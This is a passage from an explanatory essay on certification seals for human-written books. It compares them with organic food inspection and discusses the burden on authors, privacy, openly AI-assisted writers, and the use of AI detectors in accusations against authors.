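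The comparison with food is weakest on inspection. An organic inspector can visit the farm, test the crop for pesticides and compare the amount of grain sold with what the fields could have grown. Even so, a Missouri farmer sold well over $100 million of grain as organic, most of which wasn't, before a court sentenced him for fraud in 2019. Nobody inspects a novelist at work. The nearest thing to a pesticide test is an AI detector, and the nearest thing to checking sales against the size of the fields is the Guild's limit of ten titles a year, which is a generous estimate of what one person can write.

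### Who carries the burden

Seals make people who worked in the ordinary way prove that they did. The fee is a small part of that burden, since an author who sells an e-book at $4.99 and keeps 70% recovers the $10 with three extra copies. Keeping a complete record of a novel that took six years is much harder, especially for people who write in short bursts on whatever is at hand. One possible model for easing the burden is the American organic rules, which let farms that sell no more than $5,000 of organic produce a year call it organic without certification, though they can't use the official seal.

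Certification also reduces authors' privacy. A full log records the hours somebody works and every sentence they discarded. The identity check is reasonable for most authors, but it may deter those who use a pen name because they fear an employer or a former partner.

The seals also offer nothing to writers who use AI and are open about it. In Fortune (2026), a memoirist who disclosed AI help complains that publishing "judges the confession" and not the book. One award gave the memoir a medal with the AI use openly disclosed, but the author didn't enter another because it barred AI-generated work. A writer who used AI in the same way without disclosing it could probably sign the Guild's form and get the logo. A graded label, like the separate fields in Spotify's song credits, would suit open users of AI better than a yes-or-no seal, though it would be no easier to check.

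A no-AI mark can even leave a writer worse off when accused of using AI. Awfully Big Blog Adventure (2026), a blog by children's authors, raises the question of what happens when a writer who has adopted such a mark is asked to prove the claim. A mark that rests on the writer's word is no defence, because the accuser already doubts that word. The writer may also be accused of breaching the mark's licence.

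The Guild opposes forcing writers to use recording tools, 凤凰网 reports. It also argues that publishers should never cancel a contract on a detector's result alone and must give accused authors a full chance to answer. This is the right principle, since whoever makes an accusation should have to support it. It will be hard to maintain if recording becomes common, because an agent choosing between two promising debuts will be tempted to pick the writer who has a complete log.
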